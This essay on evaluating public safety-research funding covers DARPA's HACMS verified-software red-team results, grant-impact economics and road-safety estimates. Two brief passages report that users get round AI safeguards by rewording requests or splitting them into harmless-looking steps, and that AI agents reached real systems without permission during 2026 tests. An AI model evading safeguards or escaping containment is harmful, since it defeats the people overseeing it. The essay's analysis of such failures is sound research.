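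The defenders ran the camera software on Linux in its own partition, on top of the seL4 kernel, rather than trying to make the software itself safe. The kernel's proofs show that a program in one partition cannot change data elsewhere without permission. Boeing's engineers, who were not verification specialists, did most of the work on the helicopter.

The team's failure against the rebuilt vehicles is strong evidence because the same team had succeeded against the originals. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of the proofs. The original quadcopter had no security at all, while the rebuilt one accepted messages only from authorised senders, so ordinary authentication might have stopped the first attack without any proofs. The partition test is more informative because the attackers started inside the system, where only the separation between its parts could stop them.

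DARPA's *HACMS*, a case study on the agency's website, claims that the system "has yet to be successfully hacked". The attackers' final report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), says that the defenders achieved an unprecedented level of security against many important kinds of attack, but that vulnerabilities remained. An aircraft could leave its permitted area, and a ground vehicle could be made to hit obstacles because the engineers had modelled its braking badly. Communications, which DARPA had largely left out of the programme's scope, were another weak point. Non-experts could also misuse the tools and believe they had guarantees they did not have.

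Both accounts may be accurate, since DARPA's claim seems to be about the helicopter and Draper's findings cover all the vehicles. Draper's report still deserves more weight on what went wrong, because Draper's job was to find faults, whereas HACMS's managers wrote the 2017 article and DARPA wrote the case study.

Tests of CompCert, the verified compiler, had similar results. The researcher John Regehr and his colleagues tested compilers with randomly generated programs and reported 325 bugs. The few in CompCert were in a part that had no proof and in its description of the hardware. In about six years of processor time, the tests found none of the errors in CompCert's verified core that they had found in other compilers. In both cases the proofs held, and the failures came from parts the proofs didn't cover or from assumptions they made.

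### What the proofs cost, and how far they spread

According to Fisher and colleagues, writing the seL4 kernel took two person-years, proving it correct took another 11, and building better proof tools took nine. Trustworthy Systems, the Australian research group behind the kernel, puts the total at about 25 person-years and estimates that a second attempt would take fewer than ten. These figures differ slightly from ARIA's because people count the supporting research differently.

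The group estimates that verified critical software costs $200 to $400 per line. Conventional certification at a high security level costs about $1,000 per line by an industry rule of thumb, so proofs can be cheaper where a customer already demands strong assurance. *Verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (microkerneldude, 2016) put the cost of verified software at two to three times that of ordinary software, which is what most companies build.

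HACMS kept its costs down by not proving all of its code correct. The quadcopter had about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code, and full proofs at $200 to $400 per line would have cost $16 million to $32 million. The defenders instead wrote much of the code in a restricted programming language that rules out a common type of memory error, and relied on the kernel to contain the rest.

The methods have spread slowly. In the last phase of HACMS, researchers studied how to use them in ground robots, satellites, ships' control systems and networked weapons. Fisher's *Formal Methods at Scale* notes that an American defence act then directed the Pentagon to study the programme's methods. DARPA reports that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the US National Archives now use some of its tools. The MQ-9 Reaper drone is the first aircraft in a newer scheme to try the tools on equipment in service.

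That scheme is a sign that much remains to be done. DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* describes projects of about 24 months that the agency and the armed services jointly fund to learn how much time, money and expertise adoption takes. In 2025, eight years after the helicopter flight, DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* still called for "broad adoption".

Fisher and colleagues had foreseen the obstacles. Verified software usually runs a little slower and takes longer to reach the market, and few people know how to write the proofs. A 2006 study had estimated that the world had fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods. The name could also put people off, and a developer at Amazon won colleagues over by calling the technique "exhaustively testable pseudo-code" instead.

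HACMS therefore shows that publicly funded methods can remove specific weaknesses from real machines. The number of attacks they have prevented is unknown, because nobody has counted attacks on similar vehicles with and without the software. Only part of the result is due to HACMS, since the seL4 kernel and CompCert already existed, which was one of DARPA's reasons for starting the programme. The programme's contribution was to adapt them to vehicles and test the result.

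### Why learned systems are different

HACMS protected its vehicles by limiting what each piece of software could access. Klein and colleagues warn that this approach works only when the system's architecture alone can guarantee the desired property. It is less useful when safety depends on the behaviour of a large trusted component, such as a neural network that decides where to fly.

If a learned model replaced the program that manages the helicopter's mission and misclassified a frozen lake as a landing pad, its command to descend would still come from an authorised program through a permitted channel. The kernel would deliver the command, and every proof about the kernel would still hold.

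Fisher and colleagues also advise against trying to verify finished software, because it is much easier to write a program and its proof together. A trained AI model is like finished software in this respect, because training sets its internal numbers and nobody chooses them to make a proof easier. Fisher and colleagues add that compilers suit verification because their specification is short: the compiled program must do what the original does. A good landing has no such short definition.

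The software around an AI agent is closer to what HACMS verified, which is partly why ARIA turned towards cybersecurity. In ARIA's November 2025 interview, Dalrymple cited HACMS as proof that verified software can be made meaningfully secure, and hoped AI would make the process faster and cheaper. Kathleen Fisher, who started HACMS, was about to become ARIA's chief executive. Her experience is directly relevant, though HACMS worked with software designed to be verified.

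### What research grants cause

A successful project is weak evidence that its grant was necessary, since good funders choose teams that would probably have done well anyway. Economists have found ways around this problem, and their results are the best evidence on the effects of public research funding in general.

*Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell, 2019) studied grants to small energy firms, using data on more than 4,500 applicants from 1995 to 2013. On average, 11 firms entered each competition and fewer than two won. Officials ranked the firms without knowing how many would win, so a firm that narrowly won should resemble one that narrowly lost. Comparing the two, which economists call a regression discontinuity design, comes close to a random experiment.

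In a simplified form, the calculation is

outcome = *a* + *τ* × award + *f*(rank)

where the award is 1 for winners and 0 for losers, and *f*(rank) captures how much better higher-ranked firms would do in any case. The effect of the money is *τ*, the jump at the cutoff.

Suppose four firms apply for grants and the top two win. The firms go on to register 9, 8, 4 and 3 patents, in order of rank, so the winners average five more than the losers. Within each group, patents fall by one with each step down the ranking. The two groups are two steps apart on average, so the ranking accounts for two of the five extra patents and the grant for the other three.

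Howell found large effects from the first, smaller grant:

| Outcome | First grant, up to $150,000 | Second grant, up to $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Patents, weighted by later citations | Up about 250% | Roughly doubled |
| Employees | Up about 19% | No significant effect |
| Payroll | Up about 29% | No significant effect |
| Revenue | Up about 15% | No significant effect |
| Average wages | Up about 11% | No significant effect |

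Based on the report's averages, a dollar of the first grant produced about ten times as much weighted patenting as a dollar of the second. The true gap may be wider. Too few firms applied for the second grant to use the cutoff method, so Howell had to compare winners with losers directly, which makes the second grant look better than it was if the losers were weaker firms.

The first grant also helped young firms and first-time winners most. Its effect on patents fell by about 20% with each earlier award a firm had won. This supports small first grants to newcomers, although a start-up that sells solar panels differs in many ways from a university group that studies debate.

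Santoleri et al. used the same kind of design on European grants to small firms and also found sizeable effects. These effects came from the money, since firms that received only an official mark of quality did no better. Cohen et al. (2026) add in *America's Seed Fund* that energy awards can stimulate innovation at other firms. This matters for safety research because much of its benefit is supposed to reach people outside the funded team.

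In health research, economists cannot trace a patent to a single grant so easily. In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2015) instead compared whole research areas funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), America's main funder of medical research. NIH committees organised by scientific field score applications, while separate institutes, mostly organised by disease, hold the money. The institutes rely heavily on an application's rank within its committee, so two equally good areas can receive different sums partly by accident. Azoulay and colleagues used these differences to link extra spending to later patents by private companies.

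They estimated that another $10 million of NIH funding led to 2.3 more private patents, or about $4.3 million per patent. *NIH Funding Spurs Private Patenting* (2015), NBER's summary of the same working paper, gives 3.1 patents, or about $3.2 million each. The difference shows that these figures depend on choices in the analysis, even when the study design is good.

At these rates, the Alignment Project's £27 million (about $36 million) would produce between 8 and 11 patents. That count would be useless as a measure of safety, because mathematicians rarely patent theorems and a company can patent a method that makes AI more dangerous. Howell's figures are similarly limited, because she had no data on whether anyone used the technologies and could not tell which patents came from the funded research.

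*Opening Up Military Innovation*, by Howell, Rathje and colleagues, came nearer to measuring uptake. It compared two kinds of small-business competition that the US Air Force held at the same time. In one, officials specified closely what they wanted, and in the other, open kind, firms suggested their own ideas. Winning an open competition led to more adoption, measured by later defence contracts. This favours the Alignment Project's open questions over a tightly specified call. But an Air Force contract doesn't show that a technology reduced a danger, only that a customer wanted it.

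### What it takes to estimate lives saved

Road safety provides an example of a real estimate of reduced risk. Kahane (2015), who worked for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimated in *Lives saved by vehicle safety technologies* how many lives seat belts, airbags, better brakes and other devices had saved in the United States from 1960 to 2012. His total was 613,501, according to Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA*, and seat belts accounted for more than 330,000.

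The method starts from people who died despite having the device. If a device cuts the risk of death in a given crash by a share *e*, and *D* people who were using it died, the number it saved is

*D* × *e* / (1 − *e*)

Suppose 100 people died while wearing seat belts, and belts halve the risk of death. Without belts, 200 people would have died in the same crashes, so belts saved 100 lives. If belts cut the risk by only 40%, they saved about 67.

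The calculation needs three kinds of data. NHTSA has detailed records of fatal crashes from 1975 onwards, and for each death an investigator can say what equipment the vehicle had and whether the person was using it. Kahane notes that the agency also began evaluating individual technologies in 1975 and by 2014 had covered almost all the important ones introduced since about 1960. Its estimates of *e* come from those evaluations.

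An evaluator of AI programmes has little of this data. There is no complete count of harmful failures, and a company may not disclose which safety methods a system used when it failed. Laboratory tests may give an AI funder one of the three figures in the risk-reduction formula used earlier, while NHTSA has data on all three.

Kahane's total is still an estimate, because nobody could observe how many people would have died without the technologies. NHTSA summarises it as a risk index, which divides actual deaths by a modelled number of deaths without the technologies. The modelled number would be wrong if people drove faster because their cars felt safer, but critics can change that assumption about driving and recalculate, because the data and method are public.

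### Research and regulation together

A road-safety estimate also combines the effects of new technology and legal requirements. The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (2015) links the 31 life-saving technologies in Kahane's study to federal standards issued since the 1960s. Some manufacturers fitted devices before the standards required them.

Research and regulation can both be credited with saving the same lives. For example, NHTSA estimates that electronic stability control, which helps drivers keep control in a skid, saved more than 7,000 lives from 2011 to 2015. The law required it in new cars from September 2011. Suppose that without the law, enough buyers would have chosen it to save 4,200 of those 7,000 people. Then 2,800 more people would have died without the law, and all 7,000 would have died without the research behind the device. Adding these gives 9,800,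 more than the total, because the 2,800 people saved by the law also depended on the research and are counted twice.

There is no correct way to divide the 7,000 between researchers and regulators. An evaluator can only say what each added, given the other's contribution. The same would apply if a regulator required AI companies to use a method from the Alignment Project. The grant for that method might have been essential and still have done little good without the rule.

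A research programme can look like a failure when no law requires anyone to use its results. Seat belts would have saved far fewer people if manufacturers had left them out or passengers had refused to wear them.

### The record of the AI programmes

The strongest evidence that public work has changed deployed AI systems is still the set of fixes that OpenAI and Anthropic made after joint testing with the British and American institutes. Those fixes probably made some misuse harder, but they are not evidence for or against the grants. DARPA's older AI programmes, Explainable AI and GARD, produced useful tools but little evidence of lower risk.

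The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that technical safeguards are improving and that it has become harder to make models produce harmful answers. But people still get round the safeguards, for instance by rewording a request or splitting it into harmless-looking steps. The report also finds that evidence of how well safeguards work in real use remains limited.

Funders have published mainly plans, spending figures and early research results for the newer programmes. ARIA's account of why it dropped its largest Safeguarded AI grant is frank, but it covers only one decision and was written by the people who made it. An independent evaluator would start by looking at the applicants who did not get funding.

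An evaluator could compare the Alignment Project's 60 funded projects with the 41 that were shortlisted but turned down, though these groups are small. Suppose that within five years companies use methods from 20% of the unfunded projects, some of which found other backers. Companies would have to use methods from about 45% of the funded projects for the evaluator to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference. The evaluator would probably miss a real improvement from 20% to 30%.

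A comparison limited to projects near the cutoff, as in Howell's study, would be fairer but would include even fewer projects, so the British institute would have to combine several rounds, like DARPA with AI Forge. The institute could also choose by lottery among proposals that reviewers consider equally good, which would rule out the objection that the winners were better from the start.

In 2026, AI agents reached real systems without permission during tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and during one of the British institute's own tests. These incidents are good evidence that developers and governments cannot yet reliably contain capable agents, but they do not show that the funding programmes failed, because the newest projects had barely begun. Incident counts are also hard to interpret without the number of tests and the severity of each incident, and they can rise because companies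 have become more willing to report.

### Does public money replace private money?

Howell's results count against a strong version of the objection that private money would have funded the work anyway, at least for small energy firms. *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell 2014), an early draft, reports that the first grant raised a firm's chance of later receiving venture capital from 10% to 19%. The published version, *Financing Innovation* (Howell 2017), also finds that the chance about doubles, with stronger effects for firms that were short of money. If the grants had only replaced private investment, winners should have attracted less of it.

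The results for the larger second grant are less encouraging. In *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, an NBER summary of her research, Howell reports that the grant had no measurable effect apart from a small rise in weighted patents. Almost 40% of first-grant winners did not apply for it. Other research on federal energy spending is mixed. One study she cites found that public money displaced private research, while another found little sign of this.

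A solar start-up may lack money, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not, and AI safety is more likely to be short of people who can do the research. In Howell's figures, payroll rose by about 29% and the number of employees by 19%, so roughly a third of the extra payroll went on higher pay per person. If safety researchers are scarcer than energy engineers, a larger share of a grant could go on outbidding other employers for the same people.

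Whether public money displaces private money probably depends on the project. ARIA's cancelled machine-learning grant would have competed directly with frontier companies, but a grant that lets an economist or a mathematician work on alignment for the first time adds someone to the field. Funders could test this by asking each project's new staff what they did before, and unsuccessful applicants what they did instead.

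### Does safety work speed up deployment?

A method that makes a system safer can also lead people to use that system in more dangerous ways. This happened on a small scale in HACMS. DARPA would hardly have let hackers attack the original helicopter with pilots on board, but it rightly trusted the new software enough to allow it.

The newer DARPA scheme has faster official approval of software as one of its goals. If a method reduces the harm from each use by a share *r*, it stops reducing total harm once the extra use it encourages exceeds

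*r* / (1 − *r*)

If a method cuts harm per use by 9%, as in the earlier worked example, a 10% rise in use cancels the gain. If it cuts harm per use by half, use would have to double. Faster deployment can therefore undo modest safety improvements more easily than large ones.

The formula treats all extra use as equally risky and leaves out the benefits. Wider use of an AI system that replaces tired human drivers could save lives, while letting an AI agent make decisions that an agency once reserved for people might lead to more deaths.

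There is no good evidence yet on how much AI safety research affects deployment. Companies release models quickly for commercial reasons, and in most cases one safety method probably changes their plans very little. An effect is more plausible for military systems and hospitals, where officials refuse to approve a system until they have evidence that it is reliable. Those officials could record what they would have deployed without the new evidence.

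### Is it too soon to see an effect?

The newest programmes most likely lack results because they have not had enough time. HACMS took nearly five years to go from its first contracts to the helicopter flight, and eight years later DARPA was still running pilot projects to encourage adoption. At that pace, methods from the Alignment Project's first grants would enter routine use around 2040.

AI companies can move much faster than the armed forces. OpenAI fixed two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent within a day. Companies also train new models several times a year, so they could adopt a useful training method within months of seeing it work.

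People can also use "too soon to tell" to excuse a programme indefinitely. A funder could prevent that by saying in advance what it expects to see and when. For the Alignment Project, it might be reasonable to expect outside teams to have repeated the main experimental results by the end of 2027, and at least one frontier company to have tested a funded method on its own models by the end of 2028. Theoretical projects would need longer. If no company has tried any of the 60 projects' methods by 2030, lack of time will no longer be a convincing explanation.
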